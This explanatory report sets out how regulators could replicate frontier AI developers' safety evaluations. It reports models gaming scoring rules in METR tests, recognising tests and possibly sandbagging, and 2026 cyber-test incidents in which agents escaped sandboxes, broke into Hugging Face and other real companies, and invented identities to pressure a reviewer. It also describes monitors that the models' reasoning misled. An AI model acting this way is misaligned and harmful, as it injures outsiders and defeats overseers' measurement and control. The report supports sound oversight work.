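A regulator replicating a developer's evaluation should get the checkpoint that produced the reported result, as well as the one the developer wants to sell if it is different. Suppose the developer reports 3 successes in 10 attempts and the regulator gets 6 in 10. If both tested the same checkpoint, the regulator can make more attempts to see whether the gap remains. If the developer has changed the model since its own test, more attempts may confirm the gap without showing whether the original report was accurate.

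This is difficult because a model can change considerably during a 20-day testing period. AISI considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model, but said that how to define a close enough match was an open question. One compromise would be to test the earlier version thoroughly, then repeat a few of the most important tests on the final one.

The exact success rate may not matter much to a decision about the licence. An attacker who could make five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time if the success rate were 30%, and 99% of the time if it were 60%. The earlier result already showed that the model could carry out the attack, though not that it could defeat a well-protected company, because AISI gave the model a way into the network and included no active defenders.

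### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem, because the model often broke the rules or used loopholes to get a passing score. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, here the length of task it completes half the time, using more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. It detected such cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same harness.

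According to Research & Development World, the estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The middle one has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The highest estimate is also far beyond the range in which the test is reliable.

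An invented example shows how the rule can have such a large effect. A model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the four cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so the choice of rule determines whether the horizon is longer or shorter than a day.

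Each rule also depends on an assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task but took a shortcut, while counting it as success overestimates a model that found a flaw in the scoring program but could not do the work. Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot do, and it may well cheat more on the tasks it cannot do.

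A licensing body that copied METR's usual rule might get a figure close to 11.3 hours. A match would show that both teams had applied the same rule and found similar amounts of cheating, but the model's ability would remain uncertain. If the second team missed more cheating, it would count more of those attempts as successes, which could also change the result. Officials should require the developer to define cheating and set the scoring rule before testing, and to report the result under all three treatments. If the results lead to different decisions, someone should close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks.

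### Why a low score from outsiders is hard to interpret

Outside testers may also get low scores because they know the model less well than its developer does. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, build special tools for the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. They may also lack the developer's best prompts and harness. As a result, they can miss a dangerous ability even when everyone has worked carefully.

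AISI's cyber tests show how much a token limit can affect results. For its time-horizon estimates, the institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness. With that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. In the government institutes' joint test, by contrast, doubling the same limit barely increased an older model's successes.

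AISI keeps the limit because it makes results comparable from year to year, and because newer models succeed so often without it that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. That is sensible for measuring progress, but AISI warns that the set-up understates what models can do, so a developer could not fairly use the same score as evidence that its model can't carry out an attack.

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers used it badly, that a safeguard made it refuse, or that it deliberately underperformed. A high score on a properly scored test is easier to interpret, since the model must have had the ability to achieve it. A licensing body should therefore worry more when its score is higher than the developer's than when it is lower. The most likely explanation for a lower score may be that the developer's engineers were better at drawing out the model's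 abilities.

Officials could check their skill by first testing an older model whose best score they already know. If they get 40% where its developer got 60%, a low score on a new model is weak evidence of safety. They could also ask the developer's engineers for technical help, as AISI recommends, and train a copy of the model on tasks similar to those in the final test. The training tasks must be separate from the test tasks, or the model may learn the answers and look more capable than it is.

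### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model might notice, for example, that the company in a test scenario has an implausible name or that the temptation to misbehave is too convenient. It might then behave better than it would with a real customer, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner during emissions tests. A model could learn to do this during training, without anyone deliberately programming it, if it is rewarded for behaving well in situations that look like tests.

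In 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, examined a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found low rates of deceptive behaviour. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo warned that the model's awareness of being tested might explain those rates. The rates alone do not show whether the model was more honest than its predecessors or had recognised the tests.

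AISI also tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for unwanted behaviour, including test awareness. According to the Future of Life Institute, it changed key features of the test environment to see how much they affected the results. If a model behaves well in an obviously artificial setting but badly in a more realistic one, test awareness is a likely explanation. If its behaviour doesn't change, either the behaviour is genuine or the new version is still recognisable as a test.

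METR's 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol are indirect evidence of a related problem, which is that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on how a test is built. The model cheated by exploiting the scoring to get a passing result instead of doing the intended task. This doesn't prove that it knew it was in a safety evaluation, because ordinary programming jobs also come with automatic checks.

Test awareness can also affect tests of ability. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), whom Stelling and colleagues cite, showed that language models can do this. Before accusing a developer's model of sandbagging, a licensing body would need separate evidence that the model does it without being told to.

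A regulator can reproduce a developer's result and still underestimate the risk if the model recognises the test. Suppose a model helps with a certain harmful request in 20% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of the developer's test conversations, it will help in only 1% of them. Officials who re-run the test will also get about 1%, and more runs will make both sides more certain of a figure that is one-twentieth of the rate in ordinary use.

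Rebuilding a test independently helps only if the new tasks are harder for the model to recognise as tests than the developer's. If the model recognised half of the new conversations, the rebuilt test would give a rate of 10%, and the difference from the developer's result would be the first sign of a problem. If the new tasks were as artificial as the developer's, the two results would agree. The licensing body could therefore write pairs of tasks that differ only in how realistic they are and compare the model's behaviour on each pair.

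Testers can sometimes learn from a model's written reasoning why it refused or failed. But a model may not write down everything that influences its reply, so it may have recognized a test without mentioning it. Testers with deeper access could also look for signs of recognition or deliberate failure in the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have worked best on models with public weights, and that outside testers had not yet tried full internal access on a closed model. A licensing body should not rely on these methods until someone has shown that they work on the kind of model it has to approve.

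### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to limit testers' access. A version of a model without safeguards could help a dishonest tester plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of ways around the filters could help many other people misuse the model. Token probabilities can reveal trade secrets, because an expert can use them to work out parts of a model's design. Testers who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

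Staff time is another constraint. Company staff have to set up access, answer questions and supervise security, often while preparing a release. A longer test may also delay that release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to deal with testers and that both sides adopt standard terms to avoid negotiating each test from scratch.

For security, the researchers propose measures that other industries already use. Testers could examine parts of the model through an interface while its weights stay on the developer's computers. Their accounts could expire automatically, limit each person to the access the job requires and record what that person does. Especially sensitive documents could stay in a supervised room. The activity records should leave out the testers' private tasks, however. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai say they did not keep outside testers'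 prompts or the replies, and OpenAI offered the same on request where it was technically possible.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) write that testing at the developer's own site is the best option in principle but not yet feasible. They therefore focus on remote access and how to protect it from thieves, including hostile governments. One possible tool is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can run a test without revealing the tasks to the developer or the model's weights to the tester. Charnock and colleagues, who include Tlaie, say such tools still need to be more efficient for large computations and easier to operate.

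Both papers argue for wider access and say that existing safeguards can probably control most of the risks. This claim is most convincing for access to written reasoning, versions without safety training and token probabilities, because developers have already given some outsiders each of these. It is less certain for full access to a model's internal activity. A licensing body could ask for the less risky forms of access in every application and require the rest only when a test result was close to a danger threshold or when officials suspected that the model was deliberately underperforming.

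## Cyber tests that reached real systems in 2026

To test a model for a dangerous ability, testers must let it try to use that ability. In a typical cyber test, an AI agent must break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that would stop an ordinary customer from launching such an attack, to measure what the model itself can do. If the test computers can reach the internet, the agent may attack a real company instead. In 2026 this happened in tests run by developers, a private testing firm and a government institute. A licensing body that repeats such a test takes the same risk each time.

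### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment on OpenAI's own computers with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for answers to their tasks. They also got into four accounts on other services. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

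Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public, OpenAI linked it to its own test.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed unauthorised messages between agents and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that stopping it was unnecessary. In early July, the agents overloaded a shared service and it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company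 missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The choice of tasks made the problem worse, because agents that could not solve a task honestly kept looking for another way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

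The incident also made the test a less reliable measurement. OpenAI's scoring program did not check whether an agent had used the intended method, so a stolen answer could count as a success. Agents also shared discoveries between attempts that should have been separate, but the usual way to calculate a tolerance assumes that runs are independent. If the same thing happened in a re-run, officials could match the developer's score even though both scores were too high.

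### One testing firm, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

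In four of the runs, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran. In the sixth, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything.

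Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its staff had checked the fictional name but missed a little-known website that used it. Developers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps.

Other developers had used the same scenario. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal had written about it. OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test itself, although some press accounts also link Irregular to an incident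 at OpenAI.

A contractor that works for several developers can pass the same mistake on to all of them. If a licensing body hired that contractor to repeat a developer's test, the breach might happen again.

In September, Anthropic (2026) corrected its July report. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as serious.

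Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

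The July report had also noted, with cautious optimism, that the newest of the three models stopped once it identified its target as real. That result came from a single run, and when Anthropic later restarted the model from various points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

### Nineteen actions in a government test

The UK's AISI had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute used seven models to compare two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

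In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the volunteer reviewing the code, but the volunteer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it said several cases had come close to causing it.

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) stresses that this was not a sandbox escape. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The failure was in limiting what they did online. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible, although agents with a solvable task sometimes behaved the same way.

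The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. He found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were also off. AISI partly accepts this criticism. It says open access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Running a test more times makes its score more precise but also makes an accident more likely. The figures above give a rough idea of the risk. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten more runs under the same conditions would have about a 90% chance of at least one such action. If the rate were one in 10,000, the upper limit Irregular gives, the risk would be about 3% over 320 attempts and about 39% over 5,000. The calculation assumes independent runs, which is not quite true of AISI's test,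 because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

### Isolation that officials have checked

Governments were still developing guidance on preventing such accidents in the summer of 2026. AISI had guidelines on sandboxing. Reuters reported in August that the US government had finalised but not published a voluntary framework for cyber testing. The framework would not cover models with public weights.

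Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the conditions that the company now asks outside testers to meet. By default, a cyber test should run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers should check the sandbox before every evaluation, partly by having the model look for a way out under close human supervision. They should also confirm that each task has a solution and state which targets and actions are allowed. They should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no internet access may be false.

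These are sensible conditions for a licensing body to adopt, but a sealed sandbox can change the test. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. If the developer's agent could search the web and the officials' agent cannot, the officials may get a lower score for that reason alone. They could ask the developer to run the test in a sealed sandbox too.

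They could also simulate the outside world. Anthropic did this to recreate the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident without putting outsiders at risk. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems.

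### Live monitoring and the power to stop a run

Cyber tests are hard to monitor because the agent is supposed to attack something. Irregular says ordinary security tools also flag most of the permitted attacks. A useful monitor therefore has to know which targets are in scope.

A regulator should not rely only on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents. Live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Records of network connections are harder for a model to explain away. Unusual network traffic alerted AISI staff on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and they ended every run within an hour.

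OpenAI's experience in June shows that an alert is of little use if the people who receive it let the test continue. A licensing body should name an official who can stop a run without the developer's consent and who has no responsibility for the release date. Some events, such as an unexpected connection to the internet, should end the run automatically.

Officials also need to decide in advance how to score a run they stop. If they count it as a failure, a model that attacks outsiders could look less capable than one that stays within the rules. METR had a similar problem scoring attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. The simplest solution is to report stopped runs separately and repeat those tasks once the sandbox is secure.

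### Liability and notification

The Record expected the attack on Hugging Face to raise questions about liability. Those questions would be even harder to answer if a regulator had ordered the test. Suppose a regulator tells a developer to switch off its filters, a private firm runs the test, and the agent deletes a retailer's customer records. The developer could blame the firm's sandbox, the firm could blame the instructions it was given, and the regulator could blame the model.

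A written agreement should say who sets up the network, who checks it and who pays for any damage. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about something as basic as whether the machines had internet access. The retailer would not be a party to the agreement, so the licensing body would also need insurance or public money to compensate it without waiting for the other parties to settle their dispute.

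People outside the test also need to hear about an incident quickly, and in 2026 some of them waited months.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the developer or tester noticed | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September |
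| Google | May | By late July | September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic contacted the three organisations and Irregular on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

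ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because Gemini had stopped by itself and the company believed its safety checks had worked. This is a weak reason for not telling other testers. If someone had noticed the open connection in May and warned everyone who used the scenario, some of the later breaches might not have happened. A licensing body should require testers to tell the victims and the regulator about a breach at once, even if the public report has to wait, and it should accept the same duty for its own tests.

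### When outside testing stops

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Internal tests resumed after a brief pause. External tests of unreleased models had resumed under the new conditions by 31 August, so that halt lasted up to 39 days. A similar halt during a licence application could use up all 20 business days that the EU's code of practice recommends.

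OpenAI's response would have been an even greater obstacle to replication. The company blocked ExploitGym from running, shut down the research model and moved its weights to restricted storage. These were reasonable safety measures, but they would have prevented an official from repeating the original test. A licensing body should therefore be able to extend its deadline when containment fails. Otherwise, a developer could gain from an accident that prevented officials from checking its results.

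### The developer's premises or a government facility

Containment failed at OpenAI, at a private contractor and at a government institute, so no type of site is safe in itself.

Testing on the developer's premises keeps the weights where they are and runs the harness on the computers its engineers built it for, and those engineers can help when something breaks. But an agent that escapes is then inside the developer's network. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. Officials would also depend on the developer's alarms and logs, and on staff who may be under pressure to finish the test.

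In a government facility, officials control the network, the monitoring and the off switch, and can keep their own test tasks private. If they have the weights, which the EU's AI Office may demand, they can disconnect the test completely from the outside world. But they have to rebuild the developer's set-up and keep the weights secure. They can also make mistakes, as AISI did when it misjudged the risk of open internet access.

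For most cyber tests, a divided arrangement looks safer than either. The developer would host the model, and the agent's tools and targets would run on government computers, linked to the model by a single connection that either side could cut. Officials would still have to choose between keeping their tasks private and letting the developer help with monitoring. For the most capable models, a government facility with its own copy of the weights and no outside connection would be safer, if it had the necessary staff.

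## A worked licence application: choosing, pricing and judging ten re-runs

The following example is invented. A developer applies for a licence to release a new model and submits 40 evaluations, 28 of them automated and 12 run by hand. The licensing body can demand the evidence and decides to repeat ten of the evaluations. It obtains a full list of evaluations, freezes the checkpoint, chooses the sample, sets the tolerances, runs the ten evaluations, resolves any differences and decides on the application.

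Financial auditors follow written rules for most of these steps, because they also judge a company's own figures from a sample. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, an auditor can "reperform" a procedure, which means independently repeating something the company's staff did first, as in a re-run. The standard also lists recalculation, which resembles re-analysis, and observation, with the caution that people may work differently when an auditor is watching.

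### A list that includes the bad runs

The officials first ask for a register of every safety test the developer started on this model, including abandoned tests, and how many times it ran each one. Suppose the register lists 58 tests, 18 of which are missing from the application. The developer must explain why it left them out.

The register matters because re-running a test is a poor way to detect a hand-picked result. If a developer runs a test six times and reports only the lowest score, that score will be on average about 1.27 standard deviations below the true mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the KTH study of programming agents, that is about 1.9 points. The tolerance for one developer run against four official runs is 3.3 points, so the hand-picked score will usually pass. An official who can see all six runs can spot the selection without a statistical test.

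A developer that hides bad runs may also leave them off the register. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, states that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor starts from the shipping documents and checks whether each shipment appears in the accounts. Officials could likewise start from the developer's computer job records, invoices from outside testers and ethics approvals for human trials, and check whether each test appears in the register. If 10% of the test jobs are missing from the register, tracing 30 random jobs has a 96% chance of revealing at least one omission. This takes far less work than repeating 30 tests.

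The developer then deposits the checkpoint with its hash and files its results and logs. If it tested an earlier checkpoint, it must say so and deposit that one too. After this, it cannot change the model or the evidence.

### Choosing ten of the forty

A reported result is "wrong" here if a sound repeat of the test would not support it, whether because of a mistake, selective reporting or fraud. If four of the 40 results are wrong, the chance that a random ten include none of them is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or 30%, so the officials have a 70% chance of picking at least one.

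A re-run can miss a wrong result, because the gap between the reported and re-run figures may fall inside the tolerance. The third column below assumes that re-running a wrong result exposes it 80% of the time.

| Wrong results among the 40 | Random 10 include at least one | Random 10 expose at least one | Random 20 include at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 36% | 76% |
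| 4 | 70% | 60% | 95% |
| 8 | 92% | 86% | More than 99% |

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give similar figures in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* for a different kind of audit, which tests whether developers' staff understand work done largely by AI. They calculate that if 10% of cases would fail, auditors need 22 random checks for a 90% chance of finding a failure. In this application 17 would be enough, because each test the officials check without finding an error makes the next more likely to contain one of the four errors.

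The first row of the table is the most worrying. Suppose the licence depends mainly on one test of cyberattacks, and its result is wrong. Ten random re-runs would miss that test three times out of four. The PCAOB tells auditors to individually examine any item they cannot justify the risk of leaving to chance, and to sample from the rest.

The licensing body therefore reserves four of its ten re-runs for the results that matter most to the decision: three automated tests with scores just below a danger threshold, and a laboratory trial of how much the model helps novices. It picks the other six at random after the developer has filed its results, much as EPA announces its repeat tests only after a carmaker has submitted its own. Four come from the remaining 25 automated tests and two from the remaining 11 run by hand, so the ten have the same mix of automated and hand-run tests as the application.

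If all four wrong results are among the other 36, reserving these places lowers the chance of drawing at least one from 70% to between 53% and 62%, depending on how many of them are automated. This reduction is reasonable because reserving the places ensures that the officials check the decisive results.

No test should be exempt from the draw because it is expensive. A developer that knew officials never repeated human trials could put its weakest evidence in those trials. The PCAOB similarly requires that every item in the population have a chance of being selected.

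### Keeping false alarms under control

Before any test starts, the officials fix the number of runs and calculate each tolerance from the formula given earlier for repeated agent tests. For tests run by hand, they set other limits in advance, such as how often a second grader may disagree with the first.

With ten honest results and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance that at least one is flagged is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A body that treated every flag as misconduct would accuse two in five honest applicants.

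The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which gives each of the ten tests a rate of 0.5%. The chance of any false alarm among the ten falls to 4.9%. The multiplier in the tolerance formula rises from 1.96 to 2.81, so with four runs on each side and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the tolerance widens from 2.1 to 3.0 points. The officials' chance of noticing a true gap of 3 points drops from 81% to about 51%. They would need seven runs per side to get back to 80%.

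*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a simulation with invented data. The simulated company drew five estimates in each reporting round and published the most flattering one. Auditors who checked every third round took an average of 4.2 rounds to catch the company with the correction, compared with 2.7 without it.

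A second set of runs works better here. The officials keep the 5% tolerance, but a flag leads only to a repeat in which both sides make eight fresh runs. The chance that an honest result fails both times is 0.25% for one test, and the chance that at least one of ten does is about 2.5%. A true 3-point gap is flagged both times about 79% of the time. When all ten results are honest, there is on average one unnecessary repeat for every two applications, which is affordable.

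The PCAOB gives a reason to accept some false alarms. An auditor who wrongly doubts a sound account ordinarily corrects the mistake through further work and loses mainly time, but a bad account accepted by mistake may never be checked again.

### What ten re-runs cost

The low budget below assumes four runs of most automated tests, and the high one assumes eight runs of expensive tests. Only the computing figures and the cost of the laboratory trial come from published prices. The labour figures use published estimates of working time where they exist, and assume a rate of $100 an hour for everyone. The figures for secure facilities are allowances.

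| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for seven automated tests | $15,000 | $270,000 |
| Engineers and log reviewers | $40,000 | $152,000 |
| Human participants, expert testers and graders | $48,000 | $2,028,000 |
| Secure facilities | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **$123,000** | **$2,950,000** |

One of the seven automated tests is a long simulated network attack, which the officials attempt 40 times. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a blog post, cites a price from the UK's AISI of roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens, so the computing for 40 attempts would cost about $3,400. The post also explains that a widely repeated estimate of $12,500 per attempt for Claude Mythos Preview was too high because it applied the output price of $125 per million tokens to every token. At the input price of $25 per million, an attempt would cost $2,500 and 40 attempts $100,000, the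 figure used in the high budget. This figure is rough because it ignores the higher price of output and any discounts on cached input.

The low budget uses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average for the other six tests, about $490 per run of one benchmark. The high budget uses the top of the published range for four common agent benchmarks, plus MLE-Bench and PaperBench. Very long tasks could exceed even the high budget. The Decoder reports that AISI found an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and billions for one that takes a week. At $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $25,000.

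**Engineers.** The low budget allows one week to install each automated test and three weeks to read a sample of the logs, for a total of 400 hours. The high budget allows two weeks per installation and a full log review at 11 minutes per task, the time Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed, for a total of about 1,520 hours. Reading fewer logs is a poor way to save money because it could miss faults in the test environment, which Hugging Face reports occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

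The three tests run by hand are the laboratory trial, an expert red-teaming exercise and a set of professional tasks graded by people. In the low budget, five experts attack the model for a week, three graders work for a week, and two analysts spend two weeks re-analysing the trial and re-grading its samples. The low budget therefore covers nine re-runs and one re-analysis. In the high budget, 20 experts attack the model, six graders work for two weeks, and the officials repeat the trial for $1.9 million, the cost of Active Site's original trial. The trial makes up almost two-thirds of the high total.

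**Secure facilities.** In the low budget, the developer hosts the model and the officials need only an isolated network for the agent's tools and targets. In the high budget, the officials hold their own copy of the weights. Renting 64 specialised chips for four weeks would cost about $108,000 at $2.50 per chip per hour, the rate Hugging Face uses. The rest of the high budget for facilities covers guards, vetting and a suitable building, though a real site could cost far more to set up.

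Computing makes up about a tenth of either total. Published debate about the price of evaluations is mostly about computing, so a licensing body that based its budget on that debate would badly underestimate its needs. The licensing body could save some labour by requiring all applicants to file their logs in one format. Hugging Face describes a shared format with software that converts logs from several popular harnesses.

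### A calendar set against the release date

Suppose the developer plans to release the model 20 business days after it applies, the EU code's recommended minimum for outside tests.

| Business days | Developer | Licensing body |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | Shares harnesses and keeps the register | Practises on an older model; publishes the tolerance rules |
| 0 | Deposits the checkpoint, results and logs | Draws six tests by lot and names the other four |
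| 1–8 | Answers technical questions | Installs the tests and tries a few tasks in each |
| 5–13 | Keeps the model available at an agreed speed | Runs the automated tests; experts and graders work in parallel |
| 11–15 | Checks the draft findings for factual errors | Reads logs and compares scores |
| 16–20 | Makes fresh runs of any disputed test | Does the same, then decides or extends the deadline |

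Installing seven tests in eight days takes four or five engineers. Two inspections in 2026 suggest what a small team can cover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

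Slow access could also ruin the schedule. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), another blog post, cites AISI figures of about ten hours for one 100-million-token run. Forty such runs would take almost 17 days one after another, but less than two if the officials could do ten at a time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Some said they had only days with a model before its release. The developer should therefore guarantee an access speed in writing before the allotted time begins.

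The laboratory trial doesn't fit at all. If the officials insist on repeating it instead of re-analysing its data, they must delay the release or grant a conditional licence that they can withdraw.

### When the results differ

Imagine that the model must score below 15% on one of the decisive cyber tests. The developer reports an average of 12.0% over four runs, and the officials get 17.2% over four. The gap of 5.2 points is well outside the tolerance of 2.1, so both sides follow a procedure they accepted before filing:

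1. **Exchange logs.** Each side hands over its complete records at the same time, so neither can adjust its account to fit the other's.
2. **Find the cause.** They compare the runs task by task. The developer's four runs scored 7.1%, 7.3%, 16.7% and 16.9%. During the first two, a server that held files for many of the tasks was down, and the software counted those tasks as failures.
3. **Repeat.** With the server working, both sides make eight fresh runs on the deposited checkpoint. The developer gets 16.6% and the officials get 17.0%, which is inside the new tolerance of 1.5 points.
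4. **Refer to a third tester.** This step is unnecessary here. If the gap had remained, the officials would have picked a tester by lot from an approved list and paid for the work from public funds. The tester would not know which side got which score. If the third result matched neither, the developer could not use the test to support its application.
5. **Record.** The officials write down both scores, the cause and the correction. They use these records to decide which tests to target in later applications.

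The developer made an honest mistake, but the corrected score is above the limit, so the mistake would have changed the decision.

When a re-run conflicts with the developer's result, the cause affects how far officials should look. A broken server may have spoiled other tests that used it, while deliberate deletion of bad runs casts doubt on the whole application. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, likewise requires auditors to resolve conflicts between pieces of evidence and consider what they mean for the rest of the audit.

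The developer needs a way to object to the findings without being able to negotiate them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. For their own audits, Bodkin and colleagues would allow an appeal to a review board, which could appoint a second audit team. Any restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. They prefer the board to rely on the record of the first audit, because staff could study before a second interview. That concern matters less for AI tests, since a frozen checkpoint does not change between runs.

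### Deciding on the licence

The officials also write their decision rules before they see any results. If a decisive score is wrong, they apply the danger threshold to the corrected score. In the example, the developer must add safeguards, show by other evidence that the risk is acceptable, or withdraw the application.

If one of the six randomly chosen results is wrong, the officials can estimate that about six of the 36 results they drew from are wrong. This estimate is very rough, but it justifies repeating ten more tests. If three of the remaining 30 results are wrong, the second batch has a 72% chance of including at least one of them. The officials cannot make such an estimate from the four targeted tests, because they chose those tests for being unusual. The PCAOB forbids auditors to project results from such items to the whole population.

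Sometimes a re-run is impossible because logs are missing, a contractor has closed or the developer does not supply a working harness. The PCAOB tells auditors checking a company's controls that they should ordinarily count an item they cannot test as a failure. Bodkin and colleagues would instead mark the work "Unable to Assess" and put it on hold, with the same restrictions as a failure, until the audit takes place. Under either rule, the developer gains nothing by making a test hard to repeat, but a hold is fairer when the officials may be at fault.

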